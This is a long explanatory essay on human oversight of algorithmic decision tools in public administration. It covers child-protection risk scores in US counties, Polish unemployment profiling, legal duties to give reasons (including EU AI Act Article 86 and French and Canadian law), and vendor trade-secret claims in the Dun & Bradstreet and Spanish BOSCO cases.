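A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to test whether case handlers notice wrong scores. The county's child-protection tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores the tool should have shown. The case handlers who screened incoming reports were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. A useful reviewer has to accept wrong advice less often than right advice, but doing so does not guarantee fewer errors overall.

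In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, deciding whether to investigate or take no further action. They first read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view. Some teams, chosen at random, then looked at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the county was to remove the child from home within two years.

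When the score agreed with the team's view, the case handlers said something like "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the teams, because they had to decide whether or not to investigate. One case handler called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score whom the county later removed, which would have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the score.

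When the score differed from their own assessment, the case handlers mostly found reasons to dismiss it. Some of these reasons were sound, because the tool did not use the new report and so could not take account of a recent injury or a parent who had just started drinking after a divorce. Others were mistaken. Several case handlers assumed that parents' criminal records had raised a score, although the model did not use them. All the case handlers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant.

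A high score changed the decision in only two discussions. In one, a team had decided against investigating an ambiguous report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered what had caused the child's cuts. Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. The study covered one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the case handlers knew that researchers were recording them. The pattern is still a clear example of selective adherence based on a prior belief, and an ethnic stereotype is not needed to explain it. The score therefore offered the least protection when the team and the tool were wrong in the same way.

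### A trial in which children did better

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, give a reason to think that a score may be worth the money even if nobody follows it, although the transcripts might suggest otherwise. They ran a randomised trial of a very similar tool in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. The teams that decided on investigations could see the score for only roughly half of the households. Using it was voluntary, but the teams recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

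Grimon and Mills measured their main outcome, an index of harm, from hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool had used. The index combined six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial than for other children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent, though this figure is less certain (p = 0.068).

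The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and a child with a high score was hardly more likely to receive a visit than one with a low score. Investigators found injuries on about 6 per cent of the children they visited in the control group, and on roughly 11 per cent when the team had seen the score. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance).

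In notes from the meetings, teams with the score available mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". The score may have helped because it summarised a long family history in one number, leaving the team more attention for what had changed. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which the notes recorded uncertainty. However, Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have worked as well.

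The evidence on inequality is weaker. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others narrowed by half or more, but these changes are not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported high significance because of a software problem, since corrected. The paper also finds that teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and that this gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the result may not hold in other counties.

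### Effects that fade

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a tool of the same type over a longer period. In a large county in the western United States, a technical restriction let teams see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more low-risk families to a less intrusive form of assessment. They did not investigate more high-risk reports. The tool's effects faded over time even though teams consulted it more often.

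This study deserves less weight than the randomised trial. Its abstract describes a comparison of mornings and afternoons before and after the tool was introduced, but its limitations section says that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. After the launch, morning teams accepted 48 per cent of reports for further action and afternoon teams 37 per cent, and the two saw somewhat different cases, so some of the estimated effect may reflect the time of day. The extra reduction for low-risk reports, compared with very low-risk ones, falls from 13 to 7 percentage points when the analysis adjusts for supervisors, dates and kinds of allegation. Vaithianathan has also developed several of these child-protection tools, so she has an interest in how they perform.

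A smaller finding in the paper is that reports just above the line between "high" and "very high" risk, where the colour on the screen changed from orange to red, were more likely to lead to an investigation than almost identical reports just below it. The designer's choice of threshold can therefore affect whether a family is investigated, even if the underlying probability hardly changes.

Haim and Vaithianathan argue that decisions based on the score would have predicted removals better than the teams did, and that agencies could consider presuming an investigation for high scores unless the team gives reasons against it. Grimon and Mills reach nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that teams with the score did better than an algorithm alone would have done. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. The tools were trained to predict removal, so it is no surprise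 that they predict it well, but removal is itself a decision by the agency. An injury treated in hospital is closer to what the agency is trying to prevent. Requiring teams to justify every override would probably increase acceptance of wrong advice as well as right advice, since busy staff would have another reason to follow the score.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, each with its own range of help, and human checks on the sorting almost disappeared. The government wanted to standardise assessments across the country and spend money more efficiently, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the tool.

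A case handler interviewed the person at the computer. Eticas Foundation describes how the system used 24 questions to measure the person's distance from the labour market and their readiness to enter or return to it. According to GISWatch, each entry received between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile. The third profile was for people rated furthest from work. A review cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* found that people in this profile were less likely to receive help, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to it. The scoring rules also treated women differently from men.

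The law listed the three profiles but contained no rule for choosing between them. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that this rule existed only in the software. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the authorities published the scoring only after a court judgment. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe how unemployed people had no right to question or appeal their profile and lost their unemployed status if they refused profiling. The case handler was therefore the main protection against a wrong result.

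Case handlers could change the profile, but reportedly did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Even if every change was right, review lowered the error rate by only 0.58 percentage points. If the software was wrong about one person in ten, at least 9.4 per cent of people would still have had a wrong profile after review. Nobody knows the true error rate, but there are good reasons to think it was not small. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the designers had used unreliable data and fitted the formula to their existing assumptions.

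Overrides were rare even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The override rate also does not capture everything that staff did. A case handler who disliked the result an interview was leading to could have recorded an answer differently, as officials elsewhere have done. This would help the person being interviewed but leave no override to count or examine.

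In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated too much on the limits of people's thinking and too little on their working conditions. She groups the influences on Polish staff under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. They include practical constraints such as too little time to reconsider a result, inadequate training, and fear of how supervisors would react to a change. Because of these constraints, a case handler who knows that a profile is wrong may still leave it unchanged, and a warning about automation bias would not remove any of them.

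### Why some defer and others ignore the tool

The Polish and Colorado case handlers were probably similar people, but their working arrangements made it easier to disagree with the software in Douglas County, Colorado, than in a Polish job centre. In Douglas County, a team had agreed on its view before the score appeared and could keep that view by doing nothing. In a Polish job centre, the software produced the profile, and a single case handler had to act to change it. Both groups mostly kept the result they already had.

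The order of the steps may also help explain why the two Colorado counties differed. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the team heard the allegation, saw the score and then discussed the case. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after the discussion, when it already had a position to defend. Showing the score earlier gives the tool more influence, which can improve or worsen decisions. Neither study compared the two orders, so this explanation is only plausible, but an agency could easily test it.

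Poor knowledge of the tool can lead to either response. A case handler who does not know what a score leaves out cannot tell a good reason for rejecting it from a bad one, and may rely instead on a general attitude towards computers. The Dutch police experiment with explained recommendations suggests that more explanation on the screen will not necessarily solve this. The Douglas County teams would have benefited more from knowing that the score ignored the new report and did not use criminal records.

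### What useful review needs

Case handlers review a tool's advice, rather than just sign it off, when they have some way of finding out that the tool is wrong. This requires information that the tool did not use, as the Dutch regulator recognises in its guidance on human intervention. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the tool did not use.

Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the case handler, working alone, in 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, and they will disagree in 26 per cent. If a second look at those disagreements always found the right answer, only the 2 per cent would remain wrong. No office will do that well, but the calculation shows how a case handler can improve on the results of a more accurate tool. The calculation does not hold if both rely on the same misleading record, because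 they will then make many of the same mistakes. To benefit, the office should record the case handler's view before showing the advice, and treat a disagreement as a reason to reopen the file, which the Douglas County teams seldom did.

If a closer look at each disagreement takes 30 minutes, 26 disagreements in every 100 cases will add 13 hours of work. An authority that bought the tool to save those hours has to decide whether it still wants the review. It could limit the extra work to decisions that would hurt someone, such as stopping a benefit, but it should not count on staff to find the time themselves.

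The Polish case handlers had the formal power to change a profile, but case handlers also need to be able to use such power in practice. If changing a result requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, the office shows that it prefers acceptance. Asking for a short reason in both cases would be fairer and would produce better evidence of what the case handler considered. Supervisors also need to examine some accepted results, because if they question only overrides, staff will learn to avoid overriding.

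Case handlers seldom find out whether they were right. When a child-protection team decides against an investigation, the family may never know that anyone reported them, and the team hears about the case again only if something goes wrong. A team that dismisses a high score and turns out to be wrong can expect questions, whereas an unnecessary investigation attracts far less attention. Both of the changed decisions in Douglas County were changes towards investigating.

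The Polish profiles could even help cause the outcomes that seemed to confirm them. Someone whom the software placed in the third profile received less help, so they were likely to stay unemployed for longer. A case handler who saw them again a year later would have had good reason to think the profile had been right. To find out whether it was, the job centre would have to compare that person with similar people who had received more help.

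## Giving reasons to the person affected

Case handlers seldom learn whether their decisions were right, but the person affected often knows at once that a decision is based on a mistake. She can point it out only if the authority tells her how it reached the decision. Most European legal systems require some form of statement of reasons, in which the authority gives the facts, law and reasoning along with its decision. When a case handler has followed a tool's advice, the authority must decide how much of that advice to include in the statement.

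### What reasons are for

The duty to give reasons developed largely so that people could challenge decisions in court, according to research cited in *What's in the Box?* (2021), a book chapter on explanation in administrative law. The person affected needs to know the main grounds to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and the court needs them to check whether the decision was lawful. Someone who understands a refusal may also accept it. Writing reasons also disciplines the case handler, who may discover, when explaining why an illness is not "serious", that the file contains nothing on the point.

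Machine drafting weakens the discipline of giving reasons, because a case handler can approve a fluent draft without working out how the facts connect to the rule.

The chapter uses a Danish benefit to illustrate what reasons should contain. The benefit is for parents who lose earnings because they care at home for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. A refusal should give the legal ground, set out the important facts about the child's illness and connect the two, for instance by comparing the child's symptoms with a checklist for serious illness. A letter that only states that the illness is not serious enough leaves out this connection.

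Other countries have similar rules. German law requires authorities to state the essential factual and legal grounds for a decision, and the French code on relations between the public and the administration requires a written account of both. Danish law allows standard phrases but requires reasons to refer to the specific case, cover the whole decision and be truthful. The UK has no general duty to give reasons, though a study cited in the chapter found that most decision-makers challenged in court were under a specific statutory duty to do so. Authorities generally have to explain more when a decision seriously affects someone or when they have wide discretion.

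### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a tool trained on past decisions predicts that a parent's claim will probably fail, and a Danish case handler refuses the claim. The tool made this prediction because the municipality had refused most earlier claims with the same diagnosis. The case handler may have agreed because a paediatrician's letter described a good recovery, or because the tool is usually right and there was little time to check it. The legal justification for the refusal is evidence that the illness is not serious, chronic or long-term.

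One of these explanations can be sound when the others are not, though people often confuse them. The pattern in the old decisions may be real even if the municipality was wrong to refuse those claims. A case handler who follows the tool out of habit may still reach a result that the evidence supports.

*What's in the Box?* argues that the law requires an authority to give only the legal justification for its decision. An authority does not have to describe what happened in a case handler's brain, and the chapter argues that there is no reason to require the equivalent for software. A complete account of the causes might not connect the decision to the law. For example, a parent who knew every weight in the model would still not know why her child's illness failed the legal test. Keeping the same standard for software also leaves the authority fully responsible for the decision, however it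 was produced, and lets the parent question the decision in ordinary language.

This is a strong argument against sending claimants source code. But neurons are a poor comparison for a tool's output, because a risk score or machine-written summary may supply evidence about the claimant, and a case handler's neurons do not. The output is more like a medical adviser's report. Nobody expects the case handler to explain the adviser's neurons, but if the case handler relied on the report without mentioning it in the reasons, the parent would be misled about the evidence against her and could not object that the adviser had never examined her child.

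The Danish requirement of truthfulness supports this reply. Suppose a machine-written summary wrongly described the child as recovering, and the reasons cited "the medical records". The parent would search the records for a mistake that is not there. Asylum claimants in the UK are in a similar position, because the Home Office does not tell them about its summaries.

The authority does not have to disclose everything its software does, but its reasons should identify any output that is part of the evidence for a finding of fact. To check this, the case handler can ask whether each finding would still have support if the output were removed from the file. If it would not, the output is part of the evidence. If a tool only moved a claim up the queue, and the case handler then based the finding on a paediatrician's letter, the reasons can be complete without mentioning the tool.

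The chapter concedes some of this, since it argues that authorities should explain how people interact with an algorithm's output and what biases its inputs contain. The remaining disagreement is about drafts. The chapter accepts that claimants may not know whether a person or a machine drafted their decision, because they can always ask for more of the legal justification. Not knowing this does little harm if the machine only put the case handler's findings into prose, but it does more harm if the machine also chose which facts to include.

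### Testing machine drafts against human ones

The chapter proposes two ways to keep machine drafts up to the human standard. In the first, the authority randomly assigns each case to either software or staff for drafting, and a senior official finalises every decision. The final decisions become new training data. Without the staff drafts, the software would learn from its own drafts or from an ageing set of decisions, and might miss, for example, a change in how doctors diagnose a childhood illness.

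The second is an "administrative Turing test". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner could tell its written answers from a person's. Here, a case handler and the software each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, finalises the one that is more convincing and explains the decision better to the citizen.

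Hiding the source prevents the official's general attitude to computers from affecting the choice. But the chapter predates today's language models, which can easily imitate an official letter, so the official might choose a polished draft with an invented fact over a clumsy but accurate one. The official would have to check both drafts against the file, and the authority would pay for two drafts of every decision. It could limit the cost by running the test on a sample. Dividing the cases into two groups at random is cheaper and produces better evidence, because the authority can compare how often appeals succeed in each group.

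### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a decision about them on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The current text is in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

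For a refused benefit claim, giving reasons could mean explaining that software flagged the claim, that a case handler then read the bank statements, and which finding led to the refusal. The article does not mention the model's calculations.

The right to an explanation under the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, and excludes those for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. EU or national law may restrict the right for the remaining systems. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

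The wording of Article 86 leaves some doubt about whether it covers decisions that a case handler makes with a system's advice. The article refers to decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, but its explanatory recital, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Another firm's guide, Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, also uses "mainly". Under that narrower wording, an authority could refuse to explain a risk score by arguing that the case handler relied mainly on the file. Recitals help interpret EU law but cannot override its articles, so the text better supports the broader reading, in which the output need not be the main basis for the decision.

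According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 of the AI Act is relevant only when the person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA ruling, those rules can cover a score on which the decision-maker "draws strongly". If Article 86 applied only to decisions based mainly on a system's output, it would therefore cover few decisions that the GDPR did not. A broader reading would also cover people whose case handler gave the score some weight but exercised real judgment. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act. Authorities would then have to meet the standard of explanation that the EU Court of Justice set in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025).

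It is also unclear when people can start to use the right in Article 86. The amended commencement rules, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpone some rules to December 2027 but not Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the article that defines high-risk systems is postponed, so an authority can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

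### The French duty to master the algorithm

France's constitutional court set a more demanding standard in decision 2018-765 DC (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018), when it reviewed a law that allowed public authorities to make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The law's challengers argued that an authority using a self-learning algorithm could not know which rules had produced its decision.

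The court upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that an algorithm produced it, and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm either. Algorithms that process sensitive data, such as health data, may not be the sole basis of a decision.

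The court added that the authority must master the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. The authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

All of these passages concern full automation, because that was what the law under review permitted. The duty of mastery is worded more generally, but its history suggests that it also concerns full automation. According to an explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the wording would stop authorities from taking automatic decisions with algorithms they no longer master and cannot explain. The ruling therefore does not prevent a French case handler from taking advice from a self-revising model.

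The French code that requires written reasons also requires authorities to mention when a decision is based on an algorithm, even if the algorithm was not the only basis. Under a 2017 decree, people can also ask how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision.

The court's reasoning also applies, to some extent, to decisions that a case handler makes with a tool's advice. If nobody can explain the tool's output, the case handler can still explain the decision, but only if they have independent grounds for it. If the score is the only evidence for a finding, the authority can explain that finding no better than if the process had been automatic.

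### Visa refusals in Canada

Canada's immigration department uses software at two stages of its visitor visa process. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's account of one of these tools with what applicants wrote online.

The first tool sorts applications from abroad by complexity. It uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In an outside review, Canada's National Research Council recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The tool can find an applicant eligible, but a case handler still checks for other bars to entry, such as a criminal record. Only case handlers can refuse an applicant, and the department does not show them the sorting rules or the tool's analysis.

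This design protects case handlers from automation bias and lets them truthfully leave the tool's analysis out of their reasons. But a case handler may infer from having to assess eligibility that the tool did not approve the application. The lack of approval may have made the applicant wait longer, and the person who signs the refusal cannot explain why.

The second tool, Chinook, has been in use since 2018. It is based on Microsoft Excel and shows case handlers simplified views of complex files so that they can decide faster. The department maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers have complained that some case handlers relied on the simplified views without fully reviewing the application, and that standard templates made the reasons for refusal generic.

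One of the posts that Das and colleagues analysed quotes such a refusal. A traveller on the way to Japan needed a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours in Canada, and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The refusal letter stated that his assets and financial situation were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". It did not state what sum would have been enough, or whether the case handler had doubted his documents.

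The researchers collected posts from five Reddit forums and used software to group them by topic. About 5 per cent of the posts concerned visitor visas, and in these applicants compared bank balances, property and family ties to work out what the department wanted. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas asked whether to apply again before the birth, and worried that another refusal would count against them. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and the posts do not show what part software played in any refusal. But they suggest that generic reasons also create work for the authority, since applicants who have to guess the criteria may apply again with the same fault or base their answers on rumours.

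The traveller to Japan needed the legal justification for the decision, applied to his own facts. Publishing more about the decision tree would not have helped him. His case supports the argument in *What's in the Box?* that authorities should concentrate on giving ordinary reasons properly.

Canadian courts take a similar approach. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the record. When the Federal Court reviews a visa refusal, it reads the refusal letter together with the case handler's notes. It accepts short reasons because of the high number of applications, but the reasons must deal with the central evidence. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant for a work permit objected to the use of Chinook. The court dismissed his case, holding that an officer had made the decision and that the use of AI did not determine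 whether the decision was reasonable.

Since late July 2025, the department has sent the case handler's notes with many refusal letters, including those for visitor visas. This works well when the notes show how the case handler assessed the evidence. It works less well when software has left something out of the simplified view, because reasons based on that view can still be coherent. The applicant may spot the omission in the notes.

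### Workers who explain results they did not produce

Workers in other fields also have to explain a computer's output to the people it affects. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The five in finance were bankers and loan officers who had to tell customers whether a system had approved or refused their loans. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Lee, Lee and Mutlu call a person in this position an "explainer-of-record".

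One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell them that he did not know why. Two branch managers remembered bankruptcies that had followed medical costs or natural disasters. They thought the system had treated these too harshly, but it gave them little opportunity to add this context. The workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what the customer could change to get a different result.

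None of the study's 16 participants was a public case handler. A case handler who receives advice has more authority than these bankers did, though the difference may be small in practice. One participant, a recruiting director, was free to depart from the AI's recommendation but said that doing so felt like "the decision that needs defending". A duty to give reasons can correct this imbalance, because the case handler must then defend a refusal whether or not it follows the advice.

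Public authorities should be careful about the explanations they ask case handlers to pass on. A bank can largely choose its own lending criteria, so the factors that lowered a customer's score may be the real grounds for refusal. But a benefits office has to apply the statute, so an input that feature attribution identifies as influential, such as a change of address, is usually not a ground for refusal.

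### Checking notices by computer

Authorities send too many notices for lawyers to read them all. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, propose using software to check whether a notice's explanation can justify the decision under the law. They tested the idea on CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme.

A language model translates the programme's rules into logical statements, such as "if gross income is above the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible". It then does the same for the explanation in the notice and adds the facts of the case. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for contradictions. If it finds one, it lists the rules involved.

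In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was over the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The total of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit the solver used, so the solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

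They repeated this with 50 cases from a public register of appeal decisions, and the solver was right about 98 per cent of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the rules involved. On a scale where 1 means it listed all the right rules and no others, it scored 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income.

The test was easy because the researchers created every faulty notice by reversing the outcome, and anyone would notice the problem in a notice that says a claimant is eligible because he earns too much. Real notices more often fail because they are vague or omit something, and the solver can miss this. In the San Diego notice, it approved a sentence that did not state the man's income or the limit. At his hearing, the man said someone had told him that his unemployment benefit would not count, and the sentence would not have shown him that the county had counted it.

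The solver also doesn't check the facts, so a notice based on an invented income would pass. An authority could still use the solver to catch notices that cite the wrong rule before sending them, but it would need a separate check that each notice includes the figures and evidence the claimant needs.

### Two versions of the same refusal

Suppose a self-employed gardener applies for a housing supplement, which is available only to people whose average profit over the past six months was £1,500 a month or less. She declares £1,400. The authority's software compares her accounts with her bank statements, gives the claim a high risk score and lists two payments of £900 that are missing from the accounts. The case handler asks her about them. She replies that they were a loan from her brother's company, and the case handler refuses the claim. A weak paragraph of reasons might read:

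> We have refused your claim because you do not meet the financial conditions for the supplement. We considered all the information you provided. Our checks found discrepancies in your declared income.

All of this may be true, but the gardener cannot tell which payments caused the refusal or whether anyone considered her explanation. "Our checks" also conceals the software's part in finding the payments. An adequate paragraph would let her challenge each step:

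> We can pay the supplement only if your average profit over the past six months was £1,500 a month or less. You declared £1,400. We calculated £1,700, because your accounts leave out two payments of £900 from Reed Lettings, on 4 March and 8 April. Our software found these payments by comparing your accounts with your bank statements, and marked your claim for checking. I then checked both payments in the statements. You told us that your brother owns Reed Lettings and that the money was a loan. I did not accept this, because the bank reference for each payment is the number of an invoice you sent the company for garden work. The software also gave your claim a risk score. The score is not evidence of your income, and I did not rely on it. Without these two payments, your profit would be within the limit. If you have a loan agreement, or messages that show you agreed a loan, you can send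 them to us within one month and ask us to reconsider.

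## When a vendor claims that the workings are a trade secret

The authority could explain its decision to the gardener because it knew which records its software had compared. An authority that bought its tool may not know this, and the vendor may refuse to disclose it, saying that the workings are a trade secret. The authority may then give the same answer to a claimant, a journalist or a court. Trade secrecy can justify withholding some details from the public, but seldom from everyone.

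### What a vendor can protect

Under EU law, information must meet three conditions to be a trade secret. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a commercial fraud model could easily qualify, but a list of inputs that the vendor has printed in a public brochure could not. An embarrassing error rate is harder to classify, because concealing it may help the vendor's sales, but disclosing it would give competitors nothing to copy.

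Copyright protects the written form of a program, not the information in it. The owner can stop others from copying the source code, but a journalist who reports that a tool flags every claim with a risk above 10 per cent has not copied the code. Authorities have still used copyright to refuse access to code, arguing that anyone who received it could reproduce the program.

A vendor usually invokes trade secrecy first against the authority, which then relies on that claim when an affected person asks for an explanation or a journalist makes a freedom of information request. An authority that owns the software can also invoke copyright. Courts are harder to refuse because they can usually order someone to produce the material and limit who sees it. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, for example, EU law lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group, which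 must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

How strong the claim is, and whether it affects the case handler, depends on the part of the tool:

| Part of the tool | Claim to secrecy | Does the case handler need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Strong: copyright, and often a trade secret | No |
| Weights | Strong: often a trade secret | Rarely |
| Training data | Mixed: the records may be the authority's own, and contain personal data | No, but they need to know which people and years the data cover |
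| Inputs | Weak if staff or claimants can already see them | Yes, to know what the tool has not seen |
| Thresholds | Weak if the authority chose them, though it may fear evasion | Yes, to interpret a flag |
| Test results | Weak if the authority ran the tests | Yes, to know how often the tool is wrong |

A vendor can protect most of its investment and still tell case handlers what they need to know. An auditor who suspects a fault in the tool may also need its code and weights.

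### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned a woman, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain more. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It still told her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

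CK also had reason to doubt the agency's information, since it showed that she had very good credit. A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU Court how much of this she could demand.

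The Court held that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency therefore has to explain the profiling that led to the refusal, even if the calculation is complex, and say why the result differed from the favourable score it had sent her. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

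This approach removes much of the conflict with trade secrecy. If the agency told CK that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, she could understand the refusal, but a competitor would learn very little about the model.

If the agency still believes that the explanation contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A vendor therefore cannot settle the matter by claiming a trade secret.

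The ruling leaves some doubt about who may see the formula. The agency has to hand over the information that CK is entitled to, but the Court held that a bare formula is not an explanation, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't have to show the formula to anyone. However, the GDPR separately lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, and binds their staff to professional secrecy. A check by the authority matters because a clear explanation can still be false, as CK had good reason to suspect.

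### What applies when a case handler decides

The right to an explanation in CK applies to solely automated decisions. A benefit claimant cannot rely on it directly if her case handler exercised real judgment, but she may be able to if the case handler drew strongly on a score, as in the SCHUFA case.

Other parts of the ruling help the claimant even if the decision was not automated. People can generally ask for a copy of their personal data however an organisation uses it, and the Court treated CK's credit profile as data she could ask for. The claimant can therefore ask for her risk score and the recorded facts behind it, unless an exception applies, for example to protect an investigation. The Court also based its approach to trade secrets partly on earlier rulings about ordinary requests for personal data, so an authority that refuses the claimant's request because of a vendor's secret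 should expect a regulator or court to examine the secrecy claim.

The claimant could discover from the score and its inputs that the tool had counted a corrected street name as a move, but not how much the mistake had mattered. To find that out, she would need an explanation under national law or, once it applies in practice, Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

CK could at least put her questions to the company that had calculated the score. An authority that uses a bought tool normally has to answer the claimant itself, even if only the vendor knows the answer. The contract should therefore require the vendor to help it answer.

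### The electricity discount in Spain

Spain gives vulnerable households a 35 per cent discount on part of their electricity bill, or 50 per cent if they are severely vulnerable. Income limits usually apply, but large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify regardless of income. Since November 2017, electricity companies have entered applicants' details into a government program called BOSCO, which checks them against official databases. The company has to follow the program's result, and the program normally gives no reasons for a refusal.

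Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid that investigates public bodies, heard from people who thought the program had wrongly refused them. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by a European free-software group, describes a retired widow whom BOSCO automatically rejected, although she qualified regardless of her income. Civio also found that the program asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount. Civio attributed this partly to faulty software, but also to the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals.

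In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry objected, citing security, personal data and intellectual property. Spain's transparency council found that the ministry had not justified its security claims and ordered it to release everything except the source code, which the council considered protected by copyright. The ministry then released a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes both in its case files.

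Civio went to court to get the program's source code and lost twice. The first court reasoned that the released documents already showed how it worked. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes the second ruling, in which the court relied on a government report. According to the report, people with the code could attack the system, use it to mine cryptocurrency and reach the Tax Agency's data.

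### How the Supreme Court weighed the interests

In *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the government to release the code. The court agreed with the government that copyright protected the program, and rejected Civio's argument that code which applies the law is an official text and so outside copyright. But under Spanish transparency law, copyright can justify a refusal only if the refusal is proportionate in the particular case.

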